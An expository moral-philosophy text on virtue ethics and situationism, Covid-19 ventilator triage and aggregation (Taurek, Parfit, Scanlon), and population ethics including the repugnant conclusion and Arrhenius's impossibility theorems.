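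Aristotle held that each virtue is a mean between two vices. Courage lies between cowardice and rashness, and generosity between stinginess and wastefulness. The mean depends on the person and the situation, so it isn't always a moderate amount. Ten pounds of food may be too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, but a trainer wouldn't prescribe six pounds for everyone, because a champion wrestler needs more than a beginner. Likewise, a good person is sometimes furious, but with the right people, for the right reasons and for the right length of time. Aristotle added that some acts, including murder and theft, have no mean, because there is no right time or way to do them. An opponent of abortion can accept his whole theory and count abortion among these acts.

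Finding the mean takes practical wisdom, which comes with experience. Hursthouse observes that there are young geniuses in mathematics but hardly any in morals. A kind teenager might hide a painful truth to spare a friend's feelings, while a wiser person would realise that the friend needs to know and that hiding it would not be kind.

### From character to right action

Hursthouse turns these ideas into a theory of right action with the same structure as its rivals:

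1. An act is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would do in the circumstances.
2. A virtuous person is one who has and exercises the virtues.
3. A virtue is a character trait that a human being needs in order to flourish.

In her later version she writes "characteristically do", because even a good person may sometimes act out of character. By itself, the first premise gives no more guidance than the utilitarian rule "Do whatever has the best consequences" does before the utilitarian says which consequences are best.

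On this definition, whether an act is right doesn't depend on the person's actual motive. The overstretched mother might decide on an abortion for a silly reason and still do what a wise person in her position would have done. Michael Slote, another virtue ethicist, defines right action by the agent's own motives, and critics object that this makes it hard to distinguish doing the right thing from doing it for the right reasons. Hursthouse also allows for more than one right answer. Of two virtuous daughters in the same situation, one might take her father off life support and the other might leave him on it, and neither would have to think the other wrong.

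### Anscombe's attack on moral obligation

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe helped to revive virtue ethics with *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), which argued that philosophers should stop talking about moral duty and what one morally "ought" to do, if this was psychologically possible. Aristotle had done without the modern idea of moral obligation, and Anscombe thought others should too. She argued that the idea came from a time when people thought of morality as God's law, which requires a lawgiver. Philosophers who no longer believed in a divine lawgiver still used "ought" as if it expressed a binding verdict, without the belief that had given the word its sense. She compared this to still calling people criminals after criminal law and courts had been abolished and forgotten.

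Elizabeth Anscombe thought Kant's idea of making laws for oneself was absurd, and that replacing "morally wrong" with words like "untruthful" and "unjust" would be a great improvement. She also wanted philosophers to put moral philosophy aside until they had a better account of psychology, including what an intention is and what a virtue is.

Anscombe's argument is partly historical, and *The Moral 'Ought'* examines whether Aristotle's "ought" was as different from ours as she believed. If people who didn't think of morality as divine law also had an idea of moral obligation, the idea doesn't depend on a lawgiver. Even if it did begin with religion, people might since have found another basis for it, such as the principles that Scanlon thinks nobody could reasonably reject. Anscombe was a Catholic and believed in a divine lawgiver, so she didn't need to give up obligation herself. Her criticism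 leaves other philosophers with the question of where obligations get their authority, but doesn't show that they can't answer it. Many virtue ethicists, including Hursthouse, have continued to use the word "right".

### Does it tell anyone what to do?

Critics often complain that virtue ethics offers no help to people making decisions. A pregnant fifteen-year-old, for example, would learn little by asking what Socrates would do in her place. Hursthouse replies that she doesn't need to ask, because every virtue and vice supplies a rule, such as "Do what is honest" or "Don't do what is cruel". The vice words are especially useful because there are many of them. Someone about to send an angry message can ask whether it would be vindictive, tactless or self-righteous, and the answer will often be enough to decide whether to send it.

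These rules are hard to apply, and they can seem to conflict, as when honesty requires telling a hurtful truth and kindness recommends silence. Hursthouse answers that living well is hard, so a theory that any clever adolescent could apply must be wrong. She adds that deontologists' rules conflict too. Both points are reasonable, but they are least helpful in the cases where people most want guidance. Two people who both accept "Don't act callously" may still disagree about whether a particular abortion would be callous, and each may think the other lacks wisdom. Hursthouse accepts that her theory leads us to expect such disagreements.

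### Is the definition circular?

If right acts are those a virtuous person would do, and virtuous people are those who do right acts, the definition is circular and therefore empty. Hursthouse avoids this problem by defining the virtues as traits that people need in order to flourish. Her account may still be circular, however, because virtue ethicists count virtuous activity as part of flourishing, and wouldn't accept that a rich and cheerful gangster was living well. Hursthouse leaves open whether people can explain flourishing without relying on ideas of right and wrong.

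Defenders such as Foot reply that facts about human beings limit what can count as flourishing. Humans, like elephants and wolves, are social animals, and they do badly without trust and cooperation. This supports some form of honesty and fairness, but it probably wouldn't persuade the gangster, who can profit from other people's honesty. Still, the defenders' position is no worse than that of anyone who uses reflective equilibrium, where beliefs support one another.

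Another worry is that virtue ethics gets the order of explanation backwards. If a stranger is bleeding in the street, you should help because the stranger is in pain and needs you. A virtuous person would help for that same reason, so it seems odd to say that helping is right *because* a virtuous person would do it. Christine Swanton's version of virtue ethics handles this better. She holds that each virtue has a target, and that an act is virtuous if it hits the target. The target of generosity, for example, is sharing time or possessions in ways that benefit other people. On this view, the stranger's need is directly part of why helping is right. Swanton still has to say what makes an act right when hitting one target means missing another.

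### Do the virtues vary between cultures?

Confucius and his followers, like Aristotle, were more interested in forming good people by long practice than in writing a moral code, but they gave family a larger place. Aristotle also thought that people owe more to their relatives than to strangers, but he didn't make devotion to parents the root of good character. In the *Analects*, a collection of Confucius's sayings, a duke boasts of a man so upright that he reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that this is what being upright means. If being upright requires opposite acts in two places, a rule such as "Do what is upright" seems to have no fixed content.

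Virtue ethicists usually reply that rival theories have the same problem, because cultures also differ in their rules and in their ideas of happiness. That is true, but it only prevents the objection from favouring a rival. Martha Nussbaum argues more ambitiously that cultures are giving competing accounts of the same virtues, because people everywhere have to deal with danger, bodily appetites and the sharing of scarce goods, and every society needs some virtue for each of these. The duke and Confucius do seem to disagree about the proper balance between loyalty and public justice, and not just to use a word in two ways. But cultures can share a question that has no single correct answer.

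### The seminarians in a hurry

Another challenge comes from psychology. Darley and Batson (1973) based the experiment in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass by an injured man and a Samaritan stops to help. They gave students at Princeton Theological Seminary questionnaires about their religious beliefs and later asked them to prepare a short talk, either on the parable or on jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant then sent each student to another building to record the talk, telling some that they were late, some that the people there were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

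Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some kind of help. Darley and Batson reported percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

| What the assistant said | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| You have a few minutes | 8 | 5 (63 per cent) |
| They are ready for you | 22 | 10 (45 per cent) |
| You are late | 10 | 1 (10 per cent) |

On several occasions, a student on his way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan stepped right over the man. The students' type of religious belief didn't predict whether they would help, although it was related to the way they helped. Of those who had read the parable, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to show that the topic of the talk had no effect.

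*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) combines this study with others. In one by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Of those who had just found a dime in the coin slot, 14 out of 16 helped her, compared with 1 out of 25 of those who hadn't. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiments on obedience, 65 per cent of people followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, all the way to the maximum of 450 volts. People who heard the experiment described predicted that 1 or 2 per cent would go that far.

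Doris concludes that differences in behaviour owe more to situations than to character, and that most people lack broad traits such as compassion or honesty and have narrow ones instead. For example, someone might reliably help pick up papers when in a good mood and reliably not help otherwise. Gilbert Harman went further in a 1999 article. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he held that there is no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense, and that we should try to stop attributing them because doing so leads to much evil. Philosophers call this attack on character "situationism".

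### Replies to the situationists

Some virtue ethicists reply that one act reveals very little about a person's character, because an observer can't see the reasons and feelings behind it. The late students, like Malory, also had someone waiting who depended on them. Darley and Batson thought the conflict between helping that person and helping the groaning man explained the students' behaviour better than callousness did. But the man's need was more urgent than a recording, and a person with practical wisdom should have seen that. Some of the students apparently didn't realise until later that he might need help. Doris uses this against philosophers who think of virtue as a way of seeing, because hurry seems to affect what people see as well as what they do.

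Others reply that real virtue is rare, so most people should be expected to fail, and that one of the ten late students did offer help. Doris accepts that the experiments can't rule out a few saints, but points out that Aristotle and his followers presented virtue as something a good upbringing could produce. If hardly anyone can get close to it, the theory loses much of its appeal. Robert Adams suggests settling for "frail and fragmentary" virtues, so that a person could be brave in battle but not at work. He then has to give up the idea that practical wisdom unites all the virtues. Alfano agrees that most people lack robust traits but recommends attributing virtues to them anyway, because adults who are told they are generous become more so.

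The evidence now supports something between Harman's view and Aristotle's. Some of the striking results are fragile. When Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy repeated the dime experiment in 1974, they found no such effect. Studies that observe people many times also give a different impression from studies of one act. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found an average correlation of only about 0.23 between one test of honesty and another. So a child who cheated in a test might well not steal. But averages are much more predictable than single acts. If *r* is the correlation between two tests, the expected correlation between the average of *n* tests and the average of *n* similar ones is

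*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With nine tests and *r* = 0.23, this is 2.07 / 2.84, or about 0.73. William Fleeson found the same pattern in 2001 when he had people record their behaviour several times a day for two or three weeks. Each person's behaviour varied a lot from hour to hour, but their average was very stable.

People do differ in character, and Harman was wrong to deny it. But these differences don't reliably predict what someone will do on a particular occasion, especially an unusual one, and they fall far short of supporting Aristotle's claim that a good person will never act viciously. Hursthouse's definition of right action is compatible with this, because it requires only that we can work out what a virtuous person would do, even if we have never met one. Her claim that people need the virtues to flourish is more vulnerable, since it matters less if nobody can acquire them.

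To draw a practical lesson from situationism, Doris imagines that a flirtatious colleague invites a married person to dinner while the spouse is away. Someone who trusts their own good character will go, and may regret it. Doris recommends staying at home. A virtue ethicist can agree, because knowing one's own weaknesses is part of practical wisdom. But a perfectly faithful person could go safely, so "Do what a virtuous person would do" seems to give everybody else the wrong advice. One repair is to ask what a virtuous person would advise you to do, given your weaknesses. That gives the right answer about the dinner, but it makes the standard the virtuous person's judgement rather than their conduct.

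## Too few ventilators and the choice of whom to save

Aristotle thought practical wisdom comes with experience, but until 2020 few doctors in rich countries had had to choose which patients could have a ventilator, the machine that breathes for people whose lungs are failing. In early March 2020, Covid-19 patients were overwhelming some hospitals around Milan, and doctors there had to start choosing. At the worst point, some hospitals were also rationing oxygen.

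American doctors expected similar shortages. *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, published by Emanuel, Persad and colleagues in March 2020, reported about 62,000 full-featured ventilators in the United States and estimated that 960,000 people would need intensive care even if only 5 per cent of the population became infected. These people wouldn't all fall ill at once, but some places would have large outbreaks, and hospitals would probably run out of trained staff before ventilators. Emanuel and colleagues wanted doctors to have rules in advance, so that a patient's survival wouldn't depend on which hospital they went to or who was on duty.

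### Four sets of rules

Vergano, Bertolini and colleagues (2020) wrote *Clinical Ethics Recommendations for the Allocation of Intensive Care Treatments* for SIAARTI, Italy's national society of intensive care doctors. They advised hospitals to favour patients with the best chance of successful treatment and the "greatest life expectancy", and warned that an age limit might become necessary. They also advised doctors to treat each admission as a trial, review it daily, and stop intensive care if the patient wasn't responding.

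Emanuel and colleagues put saving the most lives first. They would have doctors consider how many years patients would gain only when their chances of survival were similar, and choose by lottery if the expected years were similar too. They would also give health workers some priority because other patients depend on them.

New York State published guidelines for allocating ventilators in 2015. They exclude patients who are very likely to die even with treatment and rank the rest by a score for how badly their organs are failing. Doctors then reassess patients at fixed times. *Allocating Ventilators in a Pandemic* (2020) explains that doctors take patients who aren't improving off the ventilator so that someone else can use it.

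Germany's rules began with a lawsuit that nine disabled people filed in June 2020, arguing that the lack of federal guidance left them at risk of discrimination, according to Human Rights Watch's *German Court Orders Protection of People with Disabilities in Triage Decisions* (2022). In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court (2021) ruled that lawmakers had failed in their duty to protect disabled people, but let lawmakers decide how to fulfill it. A year later, parliament passed section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act, which allowed doctors to compare patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival and forbade them to take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

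| Rules | Main aim | Role of age | Moving a ventilator to another patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2020 | Best chance of survival and longest life expectancy | Possible age limit | Allowed if the first patient isn't responding |
| Emanuel and colleagues, 2020 | Most lives, then most life-years | Matters mainly through life expectancy | Allowed |
| New York, 2015 | Most lives | Can break a tie in favour of a child | Allowed after a reassessment |
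| Germany, 2022 | Best short-term chance of survival | None | Forbidden |

The German law lasted less than three years. According to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, fourteen doctors challenged it together with the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. In September 2025 the Court declared section 5c void because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The Court reasoned that the law dealt with the consequences of a pandemic instead of fighting the pandemic, so the matter belonged to the states. Germany's disability commissioners noted in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) that the Court hadn't considered the substance of the rules. Its decision is therefore not evidence that they were unfair. The Berlin government said in a written answer to the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, that it would work with the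 other states towards new, nationally coordinated rules.

The disagreement about moving ventilators resembles the one about killing and letting die. *Allocating Ventilators in a Pandemic* notes that less than fifty years earlier, doctors had argued that withdrawing a ventilator was killing. Emanuel and colleagues deny this and think doctors may withdraw one without the patient's consent. Someone who agrees can say that the doctor merely stops giving help, as you would by unplugging yourself from Thomson's violinist. But a patient already on a ventilator may survive if nobody interferes, so taking it away can seem worse than never providing it.

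### Four patients and one ventilator

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and won't get another for 20 days. Nina, Omar and Rita need it now. Tom is at an earlier stage of the illness and will need it in 10 days. Each of them will die without it.

| Patient | Age | Chance of survival on the ventilator | Days needed | Years left after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 28 | 40% | 20 | 55 |
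| Omar | 55 | 20% | 20 | 25 |
| Rita | 68 | 80% | 10 | 14 |
| Tom | 72 | 80% | 10 | 10 |

The hospital can treat Nina, or Omar, or Rita followed by Tom. Adding up the patients' chances of survival gives the expected number of survivors. Expected life-years are the sum of each patient's chance of survival multiplied by the years they would have left. Treating Nina gives 0.4 × 55 = 22 life-years, while treating Rita and Tom gives (0.8 × 14) + (0.8 × 10) = 19.2.

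| Criterion | Who gets the ventilator | Expected survivors | Expected life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | Rita, then Tom | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Most life-years | Nina | 0.4 | 22 |
| Worst off first (sickest) | Omar | 0.2 | 5 |
| Worst off first (youngest) | Nina | 0.4 | 22 |
| Lottery between the three options | Each patient has a 1 in 3 chance | 0.73 | 15.4 |

Emanuel and colleagues would choose Rita first and Tom second, because the patients' chances of survival differ so much. New York's and Germany's rules would probably also favour Rita. The Italian recommendations are harder to apply, because Rita has the best chance of survival but Nina has the longest life expectancy. With an age limit of 65, Nina would get the ventilator.

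Now suppose that Omar went on the ventilator yesterday, before the others arrived. The German law would have let him keep it for as long as he needed it, which would have reduced the expected number of survivors by about 1.4. Under the proposal by Emanuel and colleagues, doctors could move it to Rita.

The two versions of "worst off first" favour different patients, because Omar is sicker but Nina has had fewer years of life. Emanuel argued in *Who Should Be Saved First?* that a 20-year-old should have priority over an older patient with a similar prognosis. His reason was that someone who dies at 20 has missed more of a full life, not that young people are worth more. This argument from fairness could favour Nina even if she and Rita had the same number of years left.

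A lottery treats all four patients equally, but the expected number of survivors is less than half that under the first criterion. Emanuel and colleagues reject first come, first served, which may look like a natural lottery, because it favours people who live near hospitals and because people who catch the disease late, perhaps after carefully following health advice, would find every ventilator in use.

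Saving the most lives isn't neutral between patients either. Suppose only Nina and Rita needed the ventilator. Rita would normally get it, but if a disability lowered her chance of survival to 30 per cent, it would go to Nina. *Allocating Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Brown, Goodwin and colleagues, 2020) criticised Emanuel and colleagues for not discussing bias and discrimination. The University of Pittsburgh's framework (2021) aimed both to save as many lives as possible and to promote fair access to care. The German law protected disabled people from judgements about their life expectancy, but a lower short-term chance of survival could still count against them.

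### Taurek's coin

Anyone who chooses Rita and Tom because two lives are more than one relies on aggregation, adding up benefits or harms to different people. To isolate the issue, suppose that Nina's chance is also 80 per cent and that we ignore Omar and everyone's age. Nina still needs the ventilator for 20 days, so the hospital can save either Nina or both Rita and Tom.

Most people think a hospital should save two patients rather than one. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that it has to. He used Foot's example, in which you own a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. If David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek thought you may choose what is best for David if David may choose it himself. He concluded that you have no duty to save the five unless you have a special obligation to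 them, such as one created by a promise.

Many people would answer that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagined David asking, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose a life, as David would, but nobody would lose five lives. Taurek also argued that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five rather than one because he cares about objects for their value to him, but he cares about people because of what their lives mean to them. He would therefore flip a coin to give all six people an equal chance of survival, and would do the same if there were fifty people on one side.

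In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Parfit replied that David may save himself because the life at stake is his own. You wouldn't be saving your own life by giving David the drug, so that reason doesn't apply to you. Suppose you can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. If the second stranger may keep the arm rather than save the first stranger's life, Taurek's principle implies that you may also save the arm and let the first stranger die, which Taurek accepted but hardly anyone else would.

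Parfit also thought that we can make sense of adding up suffering. A person could reasonably decide that fifty headaches would be worse than one migraine. If the fifty headaches were spread across fifty people, there would still be about as much suffering, even though no one would feel all of it. This shows that the idea of a total makes sense, but not that the total is what matters morally, because one person with fifty headaches is much worse off than any of fifty people with one each.

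Taurek thought that flipping a coin shows equal concern for everyone, because it gives each person an equal chance. In his best-known reply, Parfit instead gave each person's survival equal weight, writing, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Both are natural descriptions of equality.

*Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices. Someone who follows Taurek has no preference between saving Nina and saving Rita, or between saving Nina and saving both Rita and Tom. But saving Rita and Tom is surely better than saving Rita alone, so it seems that saving Nina can't be exactly as good as each of those options. Taurek's follower could reply that having no preference isn't the same as judging two options exactly equal. You might be unable to choose between two careers, and still be unable to choose after one offers slightly more money.

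Taurek's view is less radical for hospitals than it appears, because he treated shared resources differently. He imagined a Coast Guard captain who can evacuate either many people from the north of an island or a few from the south. The captain may have a duty to go north, because people who pay for a rescue ship together could agree in advance to save the larger number. Public ventilators are similar. If you were equally likely to turn out to be Nina, Rita or Tom, your chance of surviving would be about 53 per cent (2/3 × 80 per cent) under a policy of saving the two, but only 40 per cent (1/2 × 80 per cent) with a coin toss.

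But Taurek added that people who already knew they would live in the south couldn't regard such a policy as giving them an equal share. Someone with a chronic illness may likewise know that they would need a ventilator for longer than most people, so their taxes would pay for ventilators that the policy was likely to give to others. Parfit thought the fair solution was for those who benefit to pay the loser's share. That might work for a rescue service, but a tax refund seems inadequate for someone who fears being left to die.

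### Scanlon and the television viewers

T. M. Scanlon wanted to avoid both Taurek's conclusion and the utilitarian method of adding up benefits and harms across people. In the contractualist theory he set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), anyone who rejects a principle has to object on their own behalf. Otsuka explains in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* that this kind of contractualism does not allow people to combine their claims into a larger one.

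*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes the example Scanlon used to show why this matters. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury won't get worse if he waits an hour for the match to end. If his hour of pain is a million times as bad as one viewer's disappointment, a utilitarian who adds these up should leave him there when more than a million people are watching. Scanlon thought we should free him at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

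Bertram joked that many football fans wouldn't share this judgement. The case is still a strong counterexample to unrestricted aggregation, and it would be stronger if Jones's pain lasted a week.

The same restriction makes it hard to explain why the hospital should save Rita and Tom rather than Nina. Neither Rita nor Tom has a stronger individual complaint than Nina. Scanlon's answer, which he took from Kamm, is an argument about breaking ties:

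1. If only Nina and Rita needed the ventilator, their claims would balance.
2. Now Tom needs it too, and the hospital could save him along with Rita.
3. If the hospital still chose as though Tom weren't there, Tom could complain that it was giving his life no weight.
4. So Tom's claim must make a difference, and it breaks the tie in favour of saving two.

Otsuka has objected that this combines claims after all. Neither Tom's claim nor Rita's can outweigh Nina's on its own. Tom's claim makes the difference only because Rita's is already on the same side. Scanlon can reply that no one is adding up losses, since each claim is considered separately, but in this case the result is the same as if the losses were added.

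A lottery could also meet Tom's complaint. In one version, the hospital draws one of the three names and treats that patient and anyone else it can also save. Nina has a 1 in 3 chance, and Rita and Tom each have a 2 in 3 chance, because drawing either of their names saves both. Tom's presence makes a difference, since without Tom, Nina and Rita would each have had an even chance. Scanlon's argument therefore shows at most that Tom must count for something, not that the hospital must always save the larger group. *How the Numbers Count* lists Timmermann, whose work on Kant's murderer came up earlier, among the defenders of lotteries.

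Tie-breaking also needs a limit. Kamm describes a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a third person's sore throat. It would be wrong to let the sore throat decide who lives. Many philosophers therefore accept limited aggregation, the view that smaller claims can add up only if they are serious enough compared with the largest one. This could explain why Tom's life counts against Nina's while the viewers' disappointment doesn't count against Jones's pain. But it is hard to say where the limit falls. Two extra years of life matter much more than a sore throat, but it isn't obvious that they should decide which of two people lives.

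*Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) reports that Scanlon's argument hasn't persuaded its critics and offers a new solution to the numbers problem. The original four patients are an even harder case for a contractualist because their claims aren't tied. Nina stands to lose the most years, but Rita is twice as likely to benefit. A contractualist needs to decide how much each of these facts matters before comparing the patients' complaints.

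### Parfit's mountain

Parfit came to believe that the main moral theories conflict less deeply than they seem to. He developed the idea in lectures published as *What We Could Rationally Will* (2004) and then in *On What Matters* (2011). He compared Kantians, contractualists and rule consequentialists to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. If he is right, some of the disagreement in ethics exists because supporters of these theories haven't finished improving them.

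His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The best version of Kant's formula tells everyone to follow principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
2. There are some principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
3. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose these principles, and no one's other reasons are strong enough to make that choice irrational.
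4. There are no other principles that everyone could rationally choose.
5. So the Kantian formula tells people to follow the principles that would make things go best, as rule consequentialists recommend.
6. Anyone who objects to these principles must favour an alternative to which someone else has a stronger objection. So no one could reasonably reject them, and contractualists should accept them too.

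Parfit called the result the Triple Theory. In *Responses* (2017), he wrote that both Kant's and Scanlon's formulas need revising before they support rule consequentialism. Kant asked what the person acting could will. If Kant's rich man was certain that he would never need help, he might be able to will a world without it. Parfit asked what *everyone* could rationally choose, including the people who would starve in that world. He also asked Scanlon to drop the requirement that people object only on their own behalf.

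McNaughton and Rawling (2014), in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, object that the theories agree because Parfit modified them until they did. Agreement between three theories is much weaker evidence that they are correct if one person revised two of them than if they were developed separately. Parfit could answer that he had independent reasons for each change, as the example of the rich man suggests. That is a good answer for Kant's formula but less convincing for Scanlon's, because Parfit's change removes the ban on combining claims, which protected Jones from the television audience. Parfit would have to protect Jones in another way, perhaps by giving priority to people who are worse off.

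Nina's case raises a doubt about step 3. Suppose the best principle requires hospitals to save the larger number, so Nina will die. Parfit thought Nina could rationally choose this principle for the sake of the other two, though she could also rationally choose one under which she survived. Taurek couldn't think of any reason to give David for preferring the five strangers' survival to his own. If Taurek is right, there may be no principle for such cases that everyone could rationally choose. Parfit's argument therefore can't be used against someone who doubts that numbers count, because it depends on the premise that the larger number gives even the loser an impartial reason to choose the principle.

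McNaughton and Rawling have a further objection, which would apply even if the three theories did agree. They think causing pointless suffering is wrong because of the suffering, and that a principle against it adds nothing. Ross would have said much the same. The Triple Theory also leaves out virtue ethicists, who don't start from principles, and act consequentialists, who would break the best principle whenever doing so had better results. Parfit returned to act consequentialism in his last volume and, according to *Parfit’s Final Arguments in Normative Ethics* (2020), developed it in ways that avoid some familiar objections.

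Even if Parfit succeeded completely, the hospital still wouldn't know which patient to treat. Under the Triple Theory, doctors should follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, but doctors who choose Rita and doctors who choose Nina already disagree about what "best" means. One group counts lives and the other counts years, and someone who gives priority to the worst off may count neither in the usual way. Two supporters of the theory could therefore write different triage rules.

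They would at least agree on what else to consider. If people knew that a doctor might take away their ventilator, some might avoid hospitals, and a rule that excluded everyone over 65 might make older people trust doctors less. Supporters of the Triple Theory would count these effects against a rule, and researchers could try to measure them. Their findings might settle whether hospitals should be able to move a ventilator from Omar to Rita, but not how many of Nina's years are worth one of the other patients' lives.

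## The repugnant conclusion and principles that cannot all be true

The patients competing for a ventilator all existed before the hospital made its choice, but other choices affect who will exist. Parents decide whether to have another child, and a government's policies on housing, health or climate may change how many people ever live. Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. Parfit did much to create the subject in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which is also the source of the subject's best-known problem.

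### Ten trillion poor lives

Suppose a single number, welfare, measures how well a person's whole life goes. A life at 100 is excellent, a life at 0.2 is barely worth living, and a life at 0 is neutral, meaning it is as good for the person as a life with nothing good or bad in it. Gustaf Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, follows Parfit in describing two lives that are barely worth living. One person has ecstasies that only just outweigh the agonies. The other works on an assembly line, eats potatoes and listens to Muzak, which is bland background music.

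Now compare two populations:

| People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 0.2 | 2 trillion |

A utilitarian who adds up welfare has to prefer the larger population, although everyone in it has a much worse life than anyone in the smaller one. Making the ten billion people happier wouldn't change this, because some larger number of lives at 0.2 would still have a greater total. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives were barely worth living.

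Parfit also had an argument that leads towards the repugnant conclusion without assuming that total welfare matters. The obvious response, which is to stop adding up welfare, may therefore not be enough to avoid it.

### The mere addition paradox

| Population | Who is in it | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *N* people at 100 | 100 | 100*N* |
| A+ | The same *N* people at 100, and *N* others at 40 | 70 | 140*N* |
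| B | 2*N* people at 75 | 75 | 150*N* |

Imagine that the two groups in A+ live on different continents and don't know about each other, so nobody is to blame for the inequality between them. The argument has three steps:

1. A+ is not worse than A. The extra people have lives well worth living, and their existence costs the original people nothing. This is the Mere Addition Principle.
2. B is better than A+. It has the same number of people, a higher average and no inequality. The principle behind this step has the ungainly name of Non-Anti-Egalitarianism.
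3. So B is better than A, because "better than" is transitive: if B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A.

Going from 100 to 75 may not seem so terrible, but we can repeat the argument. We add 2*N* people at 30 to B, then compare the result with 4*N* people at 56.25. Each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's welfare by a quarter. If *N* is ten billion, 22 rounds lead to about 42 quadrillion people at about 0.18, and the argument implies that this population is better than A.

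The argument moves from "not worse" in step 1 to "at least as good" in step 3, which is legitimate only if we can compare any two populations. Someone could say that A and A+ are like two careers, neither better than the other but not equal either. Arrhenius finds this believable when welfare competes with another value, such as liberty. If we are comparing only welfare, and can compare it between people, it is harder to see why the populations should be incomparable.

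Parfit doubted the Mere Addition Principle. He told Arrhenius that most people easily believe that A+ would be worse than A if the extra people's lives were only just worth living. But in the argument above, the extra people always have 40 per cent of the others' welfare, so people with a welfare of 1 are added only once everyone else's welfare has fallen to 2.5.

### What an impossibility theorem shows

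An impossibility theorem is a proof that no ranking can meet every condition on a list. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved one about populations in 1989. *Repugnant conclusions*, by Spears and Budolfson, summarises his theorem as showing that any plausible ranking must imply the repugnant conclusion, violate Mere Addition, or violate Non-Anti-Egalitarianism.

That leaves an easy way out for people who already doubt Mere Addition. Arrhenius therefore looked for conditions that are harder to reject, and developed six theorems. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems*, gives short proofs of them. One of the simplest uses these conditions:

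| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with higher welfare is better |
| Dominance Addition | If everyone who already exists becomes better off, and we also add people with lives worth living, the result is at least as good |
| Inequality Aversion | For any high, middle and low level of welfare, and any number of people at the high level, there is some number of people at the low level for whom moving everybody to the middle level would be at least as good |

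The proof starts with ten billion people at 100:

1. Raise them all to 101 and add a very large number of people at 0.1. By Dominance Addition, the result is at least as good.
2. Move everyone to 0.15. By Inequality Aversion, this is at least as good if we added enough people in step 1.
3. Raise everyone to 0.2. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is better.

By transitivity, a huge population at 0.2 is better than ten billion people at 100, which is the repugnant conclusion. Someone who added up welfare would accept step 2 only if it involved about 20 trillion extra people or more, because each of them gains only 0.05 while each of the original people loses more than 100. Someone who cared more about the original people's losses might require far more, but the theorem assumes only that some number is enough.

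So nobody can consistently accept the three conditions and transitivity but reject the repugnant conclusion. The proof doesn't show which of these commitments to give up. Someone who is sure of the conditions can use it to argue for the repugnant conclusion, while someone who is sure the conclusion is false can use it to argue against one of the conditions. In reflective equilibrium, both would be revising whatever they were least confident of.

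Dominance Addition looks more secure than Mere Addition, because the original people gain. But someone who thinks that adding good lives can make an outcome worse may also think that this can outweigh a small gain to the original people. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) uses a weaker corresponding condition, which requires only that some number of lives be so terrible that adding them is never better than adding any number of good ones.

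The theorem in that paper also concerns a worse result, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose we add a billion people in torment, at −100, to the ten trillion people at 0.2. The total is still 1.9 trillion, so a utilitarian who adds up welfare must still prefer this population to the ten billion people at 100. Arrhenius points out that someone could accept the repugnant conclusion but reject this one, by giving suffering more weight than happiness. Thomas found a mistake in the proof but proved a slightly weaker version of the theorem.

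### Averages and critical levels

Utilitarians can avoid the repugnant conclusion by changing how they combine people's welfare:

| Method | 10 billion people at 100 | 10 trillion people at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Average | 100 | 0.2 |
| Total above a critical level of 10 | 0.9 trillion | −98 trillion |

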